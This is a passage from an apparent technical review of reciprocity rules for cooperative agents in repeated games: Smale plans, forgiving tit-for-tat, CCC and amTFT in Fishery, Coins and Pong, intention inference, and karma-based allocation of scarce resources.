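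Permanent defection therefore earns the opponent much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Whatever else it tries, the two players' averages approach the line segment between (0.78, 1.89) and (3, 3). On this segment, the opponent can raise its own long-run average by 0.1 only by raising the user's by 0.2. If it cares only about its own average, it does best where both get 3.

Against a permanent defector, however, the plan's user gets 0.78, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. A steeper line reduces this loss. With a slope of 9/10, the user gets 0.96 and the defector 1.16.

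Akin also describes how the user can remove the loss by defecting above a second line as well. If the second line runs from (1, 1) to (2, 2.5), a permanent defector and the user both end up with 1. But the averages may never settle. In one of Akin's examples, the opponent's plan sends them endlessly around the edge of a quadrilateral.

### One defection and its repayment

The balance lets us check directly whether an agent gains by defecting once, which the long-run averages can't show because a single round has no effect on them in the end.

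Suppose both players have been cooperating, so B is 0, and the opponent defects once. It gets 5 instead of 3, and B rises to 3.5. The user defects in the next round. If the opponent cooperates, it gets 0 instead of 3, B falls to −0.5 and the user goes back to cooperating. The opponent gains 2 and then loses 3 one round later. With a discount factor γ, its net gain is 2 − 3γ, which is negative when γ is above 2/3.

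The opponent could refuse to repay and keep defecting until the user cooperates again. This takes four rounds of mutual defection, and the opponent loses 2 in each. An opponent with γ near 2/3 loses more this way than by repaying at once.

The threshold on γ for all possible deviations is about 0.669, slightly higher than 2/3. Each time the opponent defects and then repays, it gains half a point of credit, because the defection raises B by 3.5 and the repayment lowers it by 4. By repeating this, the opponent can eventually build up enough credit to shorten a punishment, but that makes a difference only if γ is below the threshold.

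Tit-for-tat has the same threshold for the same reason. The slope of the line hardly matters here, because one repayment brings the user back to cooperation for any slope below 1. But if the opponent won't repay, a slope of 9/10 leads to 24 rounds of mutual defection instead of four.

### Why equal payoffs are not enough

The diagonal, y = x, which has a slope of 1, might seem fairer because it equalises the players' averages. The user defects whenever the opponent is ahead and cooperates whenever the opponent is behind. Even against a permanent defector, both players average 1.

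But (1, 1) and (3, 3) both lie on the diagonal. A rule that responds only to the gap between the payoffs treats shared success and shared failure the same way, so the outcome depends on how the players handle ties. Akin describes a version of tit-for-tat in which players on the diagonal cooperate if their averages are at least 2.5 and defect otherwise. If two such players begin by defecting, their averages are equal and low, so they defect for ever.

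Cooperating at every tie would fix this, but only if the recorded totals are exact. Suppose an error of 0.1 puts one player slightly ahead. The player that is behind defects and the other cooperates, which reverses the lead. They then swap roles every round, so the totals are never equal. Both players average 2.5 per round, which is less than they would each get by cooperating.

The slope of 1/2 avoids this by leaving room above the diagonal. At (1, 1) the user tolerates an opponent's average of up to 2, so both players cooperate despite small differences. The room shrinks as the averages approach (3, 3) and disappears there, which prevents the opponent from getting more than 3.

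*Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska, 2017) restates Smale's original rule, under which a player cooperates if the opponent's lead is smaller than a fixed margin, the player's own average payoff is no lower than the mutual-defection payoff, and the opponent's average is no higher than the cooperative payoff. A player that follows this rule gets at least the mutual-defection payoff in the long run.

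The table gives long-run averages for several lines, with the user's first.

| User's line | Opponent always defects | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent uses the same plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through (3, 3), slope 0 | 0.5, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Through (3, 3), slope 1/2 | 0.78, 1.89 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Through (3, 3), slope 9/10 | 0.96, 1.16 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Diagonal, slope 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Depends on ties and errors |
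| Through (1, 1), slope 1/2 | 1, 1 | 3.5, 2.25 | 1, 1 |

With a slope of 0, the opponent averages 3 whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain from treating the user well.

### Protection and generosity

Akin turns these requirements into two conditions. A plan meets the protection condition if the opponent can average 3 or more only when both players average exactly 3. The user can meet this condition by defecting everywhere above some line through (3, 3) with a slope greater than 0 and at most 1. The long-run averages then lie on or below that line, where (3, 3) is the only possible point that gives the opponent at least 3.

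Generosity requires the user to cooperate whenever its own average is at least as high as the opponent's. The user must also cooperate in some area, however narrow, around the diagonal from (2.5, 2.5) up to but not including (3, 3). The diagonal plan meets the protection condition but is not generous, because it never cooperates above the diagonal.

If both players use generous plans, their averages converge to (3, 3) from any starting point. Akin's proof has three steps:

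1. The player that is ahead, or level, always cooperates. The two players therefore never defect together, and the gap between their averages shrinks to zero.
2. Without mutual defection, the two payoffs add up to at least 5 in every round. The averages must therefore approach the part of the diagonal between 2.5 and 3.
3. Near that part, both players are in their cooperation zones. Every further round gives (3, 3) and pulls the averages towards it.

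For example, suppose one player exploits the other for ten rounds, and both then adopt the slope-1/2 plan. The exploited player's balance is 35, so it defects while the other cooperates. Each such round lowers the balance by 4, so after nine rounds it is −1 and both players cooperate from then on. At that point the exploited player has collected 45 points and the other 50. The exploited player never makes up the last five points, but the difference between their averages shrinks toward zero as play continues.

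Akin calls a plan good if it meets both conditions and cooperates when both averages are exactly 3. Two good plans form a Nash equilibrium in long-run averages, because each player gets 3 and neither can get more by switching plans. Cooperation is still not the best reply to every opponent, since a player facing one who always defects does better by defecting.

### Rules that remember one round

An agent can meet both conditions without a running average. Akin considers rules, such as tit-for-tat, that set a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat meets the protection condition but is not generous, because it always answers a defection with a defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round. If both defect by mistake in the same round, they defect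 forever.

Suppose each player forgives a defection with probability q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Akin's inequalities show that the rule protects its user if q is less than 1/3, and it is generous if q is greater than 0. Two such players reach permanent cooperation with probability 1. With q = 2/9, a player using the rule against a permanent defector averages 0.78 and the defector averages 1.89, the same as for the slope-1/2 plan.

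*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) finds rules that sustain cooperation at every memory length and suggests that longer memory is particularly relevant when players make errors. After a mistaken defection, two forgiving tit-for-tat players with q = 2/9 need 4.5 rounds on average to return to cooperation, while two players with the slope-1/2 plan need one round of repayment.

Forgiving tit-for-tat and the Smale plan also respond differently to past exploitation. After ten rounds of being exploited, a forgiving tit-for-tat player responds only to the tenth, while the Smale plan requires the other player to make up for nine of them. Which response is better depends on whether the designer wants agents to make up for past misbehavior or only to stop it.

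*Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) describes cumulative reciprocity, a rule based on running counts in which a player defects only if the opponent's defections outnumber its own by more than a set margin. In the prisoner's dilemma, each extra defection puts the opponent 5 points further ahead, so the rule amounts to equalising total payoffs while allowing a fixed gap.

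*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule in which a player keeps a tally of how consistently the two players' actions match, and cooperates once the tally passes a threshold. In simulations of evolving populations, this rule did better than a range of existing ones, including rules with one or two rounds of memory.

### The same method can enforce unfair outcomes

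The last row of the table shows an extortionate plan. Its line passes through (1, 1) instead of (3, 3), and the opponent's best reply is to always cooperate, which gives the user 3.5 and the opponent 2.25. The opponent's incentive works as it does with a good plan, but the designer has chosen a different line.

Extortion works badly against players that do not give in. When an extortionist meets a player using the good slope-1/2 plan, their lines cross where the extortionist averages 2.33 and the other player 1.67. The extortionist would have got 3 by using the good plan too. Two extortionists get only 1 each, so either would do better by switching to the good plan and getting 1.67. The good plan is therefore the better choice against both kinds of player, although an extortionist still profits from an opponent that adapts to it.

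Akin proves a folk theorem for Smale plans that covers far more cases. For any feasible pair of averages in which both players get more than 1, some pair of Smale plans forms an equilibrium that produces those averages. The equilibrium is strong, meaning that a player that deviates gets less than its agreed average unless both players' averages stay as agreed.

If both targets are below 3, each player can replace its straight line with a bent one. The user's bent line peaks at the agreed pair of averages, so the opponent gets less anywhere else on it. Likewise, the user gets less anywhere else on the opponent's bent line, and the two lines cross only at the agreed point.

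The theorem therefore leaves open which outcome the players should aim for, and agents with different views of fairness can do badly. Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska study two players whose plans aim at different efficient outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If each aims at an outcome that gives it more than the other's target would, such as (2.2, 1.6) for the first player and (1.6, 2.2) for the second, they end up close to mutual defection, with about 1 each. They do better if each aims at an outcome that gives it less than the other's target would. They then get 2 each if each target favours the other player, and if both targets favour the same player, they end up at the less lopsided target.

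These results also assume that using memory doesn't lower a player's payoff. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) deduct from a player's payoff for each internal state its rule needs. They show that any deduction, however small, eliminates some of the equilibrium payoffs. A player may then do better with a simpler rule, which can undermine cooperation. The slope-1/2 plan needs 15 states, compared with two for tit-for-tat.

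### More than two players

With many players, each could compare its own average with the group's. Akin, Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2018), in *Smale Strategies for the N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let x be a player's own average and y the average over all n players, including that player. A good plan uses a line through the point where everyone cooperates, with a slope between (n − 1)/n and 1. The player defects when (x, y) is above the line and cooperates when it is on or below it. For two players, the slope-1/2 plan has slope 3/4 in these terms, which is within the range.

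If everyone uses a good plan, the group reaches full cooperation from any starting point. If only some do, the others, whom Akin and colleagues call dissenters, cannot average more as a group than they would under full cooperation. They still average more than the players with good plans, unless everyone ends up at full cooperation.

An individual dissenter may do better than that by exploiting another dissenter. In one three-player example, full cooperation gives each player 6. Player 1 always cooperates, player 2 uses a good plan, and player 3 always defects. Player 3 gets at least 7 in every round, whatever player 2 does. If player 2's line has a slope of 0.8, players 1, 2 and 3 average about 2.8, 4.9 and 7.7.

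Player 2 cannot punish player 3 without also hurting player 1, which keeps cooperating. If player 1 adopts the same good plan as player 2, player 3's average falls below 5, so player 3 no longer gains from permanent defection. But player 1 gains very little by switching, at most about 0.14 per round. A good plan deters exploitation when all but one player follow it, but may not when two or more don't.

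Behrstock and colleagues use a similar rule. A player cooperates if its average is at least the mean of the others' averages, and defects if its average is more than a margin δ below that mean. In between, its probability of cooperating changes smoothly. When all N players follow this rule, they reach full cooperation, and none can gain more than δ(N − 1) by deviating. Larger groups therefore need smaller margins for the same guarantee. With ten players and a margin of 0.1, the limit on the gain is 0.9.

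The rule also extends to networks in which each player meets only its neighbours. Each player compares a weighted sum of what it has earned from its neighbours with what they have earned from it. With suitable weights, every pair of neighbours reaches mutual cooperation. However, a player chooses one action for all its neighbours, so it cannot punish one without punishing the others.

### What discounting changes

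All these theorems concern averages over an endless game, so no finite number of rounds affects the result. An opponent could defect for the first million rounds, then cooperate forever, and still average 3. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) notes that researchers commonly assume endless games without discounting, but reinforcement learning agents usually discount, so they give the most weight to early rounds.

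Some of the theory still holds under discounting. In *Approachability with Discounting*, Carmona and Sabourian define a discounted form of approachability and prove it equivalent to Blackwell's for convex sets, which include lines. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) gives conditions under which one player can enforce a linear relation between the two discounted payoffs, using a rule that depends only on the previous round. The opening move needs more care under discounting because it continues to affect the result, as *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) shows. Without discounting, it drops out of the corresponding equation.

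A designer also may not know exactly how patient the agents are. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors, even if the players' factors differ. Similarly, the check on single defections implies that if the balance starts at 0, cooperation is the opponent's best reply to the slope-1/2 plan for any γ above about 0.669.

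Convergence from any starting point is harder to preserve. Suppose the opponent exploits the user for 1,000 rounds before the user adopts the slope-1/2 plan. The balance is then 3,500, and the opponent must cooperate for 875 rounds, getting 0 each time, before the user cooperates again. Even with γ = 0.99, all the cooperation after that has a present value of less than 0.05 to the opponent, while defecting throughout the punishment is worth about 100. The opponent therefore has no reason to start repaying.

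Giving older rounds less weight can make such a shortfall recoverable. Akin's results still hold when rounds have different weights, as long as the total weight grows without limit and the latest round's share of it shrinks to zero. A discounted average fails the second requirement because the latest round's share settles at 1 − γ_p. The record therefore keeps moving around the slope-1/2 line instead of settling on it. With γ_p = 0.99, the record eventually stays within 0.04 of the line, and the opponent's long-run average cannot exceed about 3.02.

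The fading record is slightly less precise, but it cuts the time the opponent needs to repay the debt from 875 rounds to 63. If the opponent also discounts future rewards at γ = 0.99, repayment is its better choice, because repaying and then cooperating is worth about 159, while defecting for the 150 rounds until the user forgives it and then cooperating is worth about 144.

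## Judging a partner from one's own rewards when actions are hidden

Tit-for-tat requires an agent to see its partner's last move, and a Smale plan requires it to know both players' payoffs. Sometimes an agent has neither piece of information. Suppose two people fish from opposite sides of a wide lake. Each knows only their own catch, so after a poor week neither can tell whether the other took too many fish or they just had bad luck.

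Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a rule, usually abbreviated CCC, for agents that cannot see their partner's actions. The agent tracks only its own average reward so far. It follows a cooperative policy while that average is above a threshold and a selfish policy otherwise. The rule is consequentialist because the agent responds to what it received, not to what its partner did or intended.

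### The threshold and what it guarantees

Let ρ_CC be the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner. The threshold lies between them:

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so an α of 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85.

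Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about long-run average rewards. The first, "cooperation wins", is that if the partner always cooperates, both players get the same average rewards as under full cooperation. The second, "defecting doesn't pay", is that if the partner's behaviour leaves the agent with a long-run average below T, the partner gets no more on average than it would if both players were always selfish.

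Against a constant cooperator, an agent averages at least ρ_CC, which is more than the threshold T. Its total reward therefore exceeds the total it needs to stay above T by a growing margin. Eventually no likely run of bad luck can use up that margin, and the agent cooperates from then on. A partner doesn't gain by defecting, because an agent whose average settles below T eventually becomes selfish for good. The two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner's best reply is then to be selfish as well.

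The proofs assume that, for any pair of policies, long-run average rewards do not depend on the starting state. This assumption fails for a lake where the fish can die out permanently, because an agent that starts on a lake with no fish left has a low average however cooperative its partner is. If some lasting, unknown factor scales both players' rewards equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that the agent instead judge its partner by the inequality between their rewards, but this requires knowing the partner's rewards.

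They also assume that an agent that is selfish some of the time does at least as well against a cooperator as one that always cooperates. This can fail if cooperating takes several steps. For example, if cooperation means walking to the left side of a room and defection means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. They address this with two thresholds, a lower one for giving up on cooperation and a higher one for resuming it, so that the agent sticks with each policy for longer.

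### Spending down a good record

Both results concern endless play, and they leave a partner more room to cheat than their names suggest. Suppose the players have cooperated for t rounds and the partner then defects n times. The agent's total is tρ_CC + nρ_CD, and its average stays above T as long as

n < tα/(1 − α).

The payoffs cancel out, so this holds in any game with steady rewards. With t = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the limit is 52.6, so the agent is still cooperating when its partner defects for the 53rd time. In the prisoner's dilemma, those 53 defections earn the partner 106 extra points. After 10,000 cooperative rounds, the partner could defect more than 500 times before the agent responded. If the game ends before the partner exceeds the limit, the agent never responds.

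A partner can also cheat forever at a lower rate. If it defects in slightly less than one round in 20, the agent's average stays just above the threshold of 2.85, so the agent always cooperates. The partner then averages almost 3.1, instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. "Defecting doesn't pay" does not rule this out, because it covers only partners that push the agent's average below the threshold. In general, the partner can get nearly 3 + 2α, so constant cooperation is not its best reply to CCC in the prisoner's dilemma.

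A fading average would limit the first kind of cheating. With a past-discount γ_p of 0.99 and the same α, an agent with a long record of full cooperation would tolerate six defections in a row, however long that record was. But when rewards are random, a fading average never stops fluctuating, so the averages of two honest partners would keep falling below the threshold from time to time, and the guarantee that cooperation wins would no longer hold. The partner could also still cheat at a low, steady rate.

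Once the agent has turned selfish, its partner can get it to cooperate again by cooperating while the agent defects, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". After the 53rd defection in the example, the agent is 1.05 points short of the total it needs. Each round of apology gives the agent 5 points, so one is enough. If both players instead defect for 100 rounds, the agent gets 1 point per round when it needs 2.85, and the partner must then apologise for 87 rounds to restore cooperation. If both players use CCC and fall below their thresholds, neither ever apologises, and they defect forever.

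### Building the agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and selfish policies are single moves. In a larger game, the designer has to train them and then estimate what each would earn:

1. Two agents play each other repeatedly, and each learns from its own reward. This produces the selfish policies.
2. Two other agents do the same, but each learns from the sum of both rewards. This produces the cooperative policies.
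3. During the real game, the agent runs two sets of simulated games in step with it. In one set both players cooperate, and in the other the agent cooperates with a selfish partner.
4. At each step, the agent calculates a threshold from its simulated totals and compares its real total with it.

The threshold has the same form as before, but the agent replaces ρ_CC with a low quantile (at level q) of its totals in the cooperative simulations, and ρ_CD with its mean total in the simulations with a selfish partner. Suppose that after 200 steps a tenth of the cooperative totals are below 90, and the mean total with a selfish partner is 40. With q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5, so an agent with 88 points cooperates.

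The quantile allows for bad luck, different starting positions, and partners who cooperate slightly differently from those in the simulations. Raising q or lowering α makes the agent quicker to detect cheating, but also to punish an innocent partner.

In many games, random variation in a total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the allowance for luck shrinks as a share of the total. The allowance from α stays a fixed share, so it grows with the total and gives a partner more and more room to cheat.

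The agent needs a simulator of the game but doesn't need to see its partner's actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 32 simulated games of each kind in one set of experiments. They note that a designer could also calculate the thresholds once in advance.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, a game much like the lake example. Each agent moves around its own five-by-five half of a lake and cannot see the other half. Young fish appear at random and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent that catches a young fish gains 1 and deprives its partner of the chance to gain 3.

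The researchers trained 50 pairs of selfish agents, which learned to catch every fish, and 50 pairs of prosocial agents, which learned to let the young fish go. They built CCC agents from these pairs, with q = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. In a tournament of 1,000-step games against unfamiliar partners, the CCC agents did well with each other, and their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting.

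This is good evidence that an agent's own rewards can be enough to detect a partner that takes every fish it can. But the defectors in these matches did not adapt to CCC. None built up a good record to exploit later or cheated just often enough to stay above the threshold.

### A ledger of what the partner expected to gain

If an agent can see its partner's actions, it can judge a move before its consequences arrive. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes such a method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It uses the same selfish and cooperative policies as CCC but keeps a different record.

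Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent estimates how much the partner can expect to gain from that move if both players cooperate afterwards. It adds this gain to a running debit. Once the debit passes a set limit, the agent plays selfishly just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment therefore only cancels the gain, and deterring a patient partner takes two. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that permanent selfishness would reduce its payoff enough. For these payoffs, the condition is a discount factor γ above 1/2, the same as for grim trigger.

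Ordinary cooperation does not change the debit. After 1,000 cooperative rounds it is still zero, so a partner cannot use past cooperation to offset later defections the way it can with CCC.

Recording gains instead of actions also helps when there are many ways to cooperate. In a game called Coins, two agents collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two cooperative agents scored 68 each and two amTFT agents 63. Two agents that turned selfish forever after any unexpected move scored only 2, because they treated harmless differences in route as defections.

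Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish agent against a fixed partner in Coins. It learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with an amTFT partner, and both then earned more. The same experiment failed in their other game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable.

The drawback is the amount of computation needed to estimate the gains. For each unexpected move, the agent simulates B M-turn games that begin with that move and B that begin with the cooperative one. With B = 100 and M = 50, judging a single move takes 10,000 simulated turns. A neural network can learn to predict the gains instead, but small errors add up over time, and the network must be accurate about moves that cooperative agents never make. In Coins, cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so the researchers had to add selfish and random play to the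 training data. Even then, the predictions worked less well than simulation.

### Pong with certain and uncertain losses

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two methods in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where both players can see everything. A player that scores gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2, so their combined score is highest if nobody scores. Cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, and selfish ones tried to win every point.

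In a second version, called risky, losses are rare but large. When a player scores, its opponent loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is still 2 points.

The table gives three scores for each version. Self-play is an agent's total reward when it meets another of the same kind. Safety is the agent's total reward against a selfish partner, minus what a selfish agent would get against that partner. Incentive is how much more the partner gets by always cooperating than by always being selfish.

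| Agent | Self-play | Safety | Incentive | Self-play, risky | Safety, risky | Incentive, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC does about as well as amTFT and needs far less computation. Differences of a few points mean little, since in Lerer and Peysakhovich's own tournament amTFT's safety score in the same game was −1.

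In the risky game, CCC's safety falls from −4.6 to −12.2. Its incentive falls from 3.3 to −5.7, so a partner now does better by being selfish. The games lasted 1,000 steps, too short for the losses to average out. In the ordinary game, a selfish player scores roughly a dozen times against a cooperative one. If each goal has a 0.1 probability of causing the opponent a loss, there is a 28% chance that the opponent loses nothing from twelve goals, and a CCC agent that has lost nothing keeps cooperating.

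amTFT judges each move by its expected consequences, which are the same in both versions, so its safety and incentive hold up. It does worse than CCC in self-play, however, at −3.6 against −0.2. One likely reason is that rare, large losses make its estimates noisier, so that it sometimes punishes a cooperative partner.

CCC could avoid the problem in this game. The agent sees every goal, so if it knew the odds, it could record a loss of 2 for each goal against it instead of the 0 or 20 it actually loses. Its record would then be the same as in the ordinary game. This would not help in Fishery, because the agent cannot see the actions whose expected loss it would need to record.

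### Outcomes and intentions

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with the random dictator game, in which one player divides some money by choosing a die to roll. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. If the player chooses the fair die but the roll gives an unfair split, CCC counts the result as a defection. A method based on intentions, such as amTFT, judges the player by the choice of die.

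Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, used a fair die that splits $4 evenly two times out of three and otherwise leaves the other player with nothing, and a selfish die with the opposite odds. Someone who judges the roller by a single roll is therefore wrong a third of the time. Over 25 rolls of the fair die, the chance that most are unfair is about 4%. Judging a partner by outcomes works well if there are enough of them and the partner's behaviour stays the same.

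People also rely on outcomes, even when they can see the intention. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by choosing a selfish, fair or generous die. The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the first player's money, at no cost. Of 30 people in that second role, 11 responded to the outcome alone, 14 to both the outcome and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. The other five gave the same response every time. On average, a selfish outcome lowered the response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, and a selfish choice lowered it by $1.47.

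Some of this was a wish to even out the money. When the first player had no choice of die, a selfish outcome still lowered the response by $2.17. Cushman and colleagues suggest the rest may come from a habit of teaching others to avoid harmful outcomes. That habit is useful when people meet again, although the players in this experiment met only once.

Martin and Cushman found that how much people rely on outcomes depends on what they are deciding. When people could reward or punish the roller, 14 of 31 considered the outcome and 14 considered the choice of die. When they could instead keep the roller or switch to someone else, 8 of 31 considered the outcome and 24 considered the choice of die.

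In repeated games, people seem to care mostly about intentions. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one move in eight came out as the opposite of what the player had chosen. Some players could see what their partner had intended. When the intention and the actual move differed, 82% of these players' next decisions matched the intention. Cooperation was also higher when intentions were visible, at 60% compared with 32% when cooperation brought small benefits, and 75% compared with 59% when it brought large ones. This setting is closer to that of learning agents that meet repeatedly, and the results suggest that information about intentions is useful when an agent can get it.

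### Work since 2025

The experiments with CCC and amTFT are eight or nine years old. Newer networks might learn better policies, but the weaknesses described above would remain because they come from what each method records. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents would need to combine outcomes with intentions. Later researchers have made progress on this, but mostly in games where agents can see each other's actions.

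*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates its partner's motives from the partner's actions and the payoffs that were available. The agent then values the partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner follows the same rule. If it can give up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3, it does so when that belief is above 1/3. The belief starts at 1/2, so the agent begins by giving.

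When the partner refuses to give, the agent considers why. A refusal right after the agent's own may be fair retaliation, so the agent holds it against the partner less than an unprovoked one. CCC can't make this distinction, because both refusals reduce its reward by the same amount. In simulations of evolving populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent that considers motives sustained cooperation at much higher error rates than simple rules such as tit-for-tat did. In simulations where players met only once and learned about each other by watching, it coped better with mistaken actions than with misperceived ones.

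Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied agents that work out whether a defection was deliberate. They used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a fixed chance that each move is reversed. Suppose that chance is 10%. If an agent was 95% sure that its partner would choose to cooperate but then sees a defection, the probability that it was an accident is 68%. If the agent was only 80% sure, the probability is 31%. An accident is more likely than not only if the agent was more than 90% sure beforehand.

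When errors were rare, two agents that reasoned this way did better together than two that took every move at face value. In 1,000-round games with 10% errors, they averaged 2.76 points per round, compared with 2.61 for the other pair. With 15% errors they averaged less than the other pair, 2.36 compared with 2.51, and in games of 5,000 rounds they cooperated with each other only a quarter of the time. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage for the reasoning agents against tit-for-tat, but in their preliminary tests the average scores differed by at most 0.05 points per round.

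Cooperation collapsed even though the reasoning agents were still good at telling accidents from deliberate defections, because more of the defections were deliberate. An accident occasionally provoked real retaliation, which the partner correctly recognised and responded to, and each agent became less confident in the other. The agents also had the advantage of knowing the true error rate, which a designer often would not know.

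In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents see what others do but not what others earn, the reverse of Fishery. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards and uses the same model to estimate the others' rewards. It can then add an estimate of future rewards to the past ones. This matters in the game Clean Up, where agents clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent that has just been cleaning has earned little but may soon collect many apples.

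This approach combines past outcomes with expected consequences, much as Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed, but it doesn't estimate intentions. In two of three games, the best agents of this kind did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. The estimates are most reliable when all agents are rewarded for the same things. The researchers also gave agents a lasting ledger of everyone's estimated rewards, which makes an agent value its own gains less if it has been ahead. In a game where some agents must take a loss to pull a lever so that others can escape, the ledger led the agents to share that job. But the agents' training objective included concern for others, so the result does not show that purely selfish agents would share it too.

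## Sharing a scarce resource with karma and virtual money

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can cooperate in the same round. But when two cars reach a narrow junction, only one can go first, so cooperating means sometimes letting the other car through. Strict turn-taking would be fair, but it ignores how much of a hurry each driver is in on a given day.

Suppose two agents compete for one slot in every round. An agent's urgency is the reward it would get from the slot, and it is 10 or 1 with equal chance, drawn separately for each agent and round. If the agents take turns, together they earn an average of (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 per round. If the more urgent agent always gets the slot, they earn 10 unless both have an urgency of 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Their combined average is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, so each agent averages 3.875 per round instead of 2.75.

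Only the agent knows its own urgency. If a controller asks, a selfish agent will always answer 10, so the controller can do no better than toss a coin, which yields 5.5 again. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, relate this to a theorem Hylland published in 1980 about one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes and no money. Under the theorem, any efficient rule that never gives anyone a reason to lie amounts to picking a person at random and giving them what they want most. When decisions are repeated, a controller can get around this by limiting how often each agent claims to be urgent.

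### How karma works

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, proposed such a limit for self-driving cars at junctions. Karma is a balance of points that agents cannot buy or sell for money. Each time two agents want the same slot, they go through the following steps:

1. Each agent looks at its urgency and its balance and makes a sealed bid, which cannot exceed the balance.
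2. The higher bidder gets the slot. A coin toss settles ties.
3. The winner pays its bid.
4. The payment goes either to the agent that gave way or to the whole population in equal shares, so the total amount of karma stays the same.

For example, suppose two cars have 9 points each, and the urgent one bids 6 while the other bids 2. The urgent car goes first and pays 6 points. If each car then receives 3 points as its share of that day's payments, the urgent car ends with 6 points and the other with 12, which gives the second car an advantage the next time it is in a hurry.

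The karma balance is the record in this scheme, and the augmented state consists of the agent's urgency and its karma. Karma points don't add to an agent's reward directly and are valuable only because the agent can use them to win slots later.

The agents choose their bids freely, but they must accept the result. Something has to make a car that loses the auction wait, such as software that the driver cannot override. Karma therefore makes honest bidding self-enforcing, but the auction itself still needs outside enforcement. Tit-for-tat and a Smale plan need no such authority.

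### Why giving way can pay

Elokda, Censi and colleagues explain the incentive with a two-day example. A motorway has a fast lane with room for half the drivers. Each driver gets one token, which buys entry to the fast lane on one of the two days. Each day, a driver's urgency is either 10 or 1, with equal chance.

A driver with an urgency of 1 on the first day can gain 1 by spending the token, but saving it is worth at least 2.75. In the worst case, everyone else also saves their token and bids on the second day, and the driver still has an even chance of getting a place worth 5.5 on average. A driver with an urgency of 10 should bid straight away, since a saved token is worth at most 5.5. So whatever the others do, drivers do best on the first day by bidding when urgent and holding back otherwise. Elokda and colleagues show that this is true whenever the high urgency is more than three times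 the low one.

The same reasoning applies to the two agents competing for one slot in an endless game. Each agent bids 0 or 1, and the winner pays its bid to the loser. Suppose one agent bids 1 whenever its need is urgent and it has a point. Whatever that agent bids in a given round, bidding 1 instead of 0 raises the other agent's chance of winning by one half and costs it one point on average. A point is therefore worth 5 units of reward in an urgent round but only 0.5 in a non-urgent one, so a patient agent saves its points for urgent rounds and gives way in the others.

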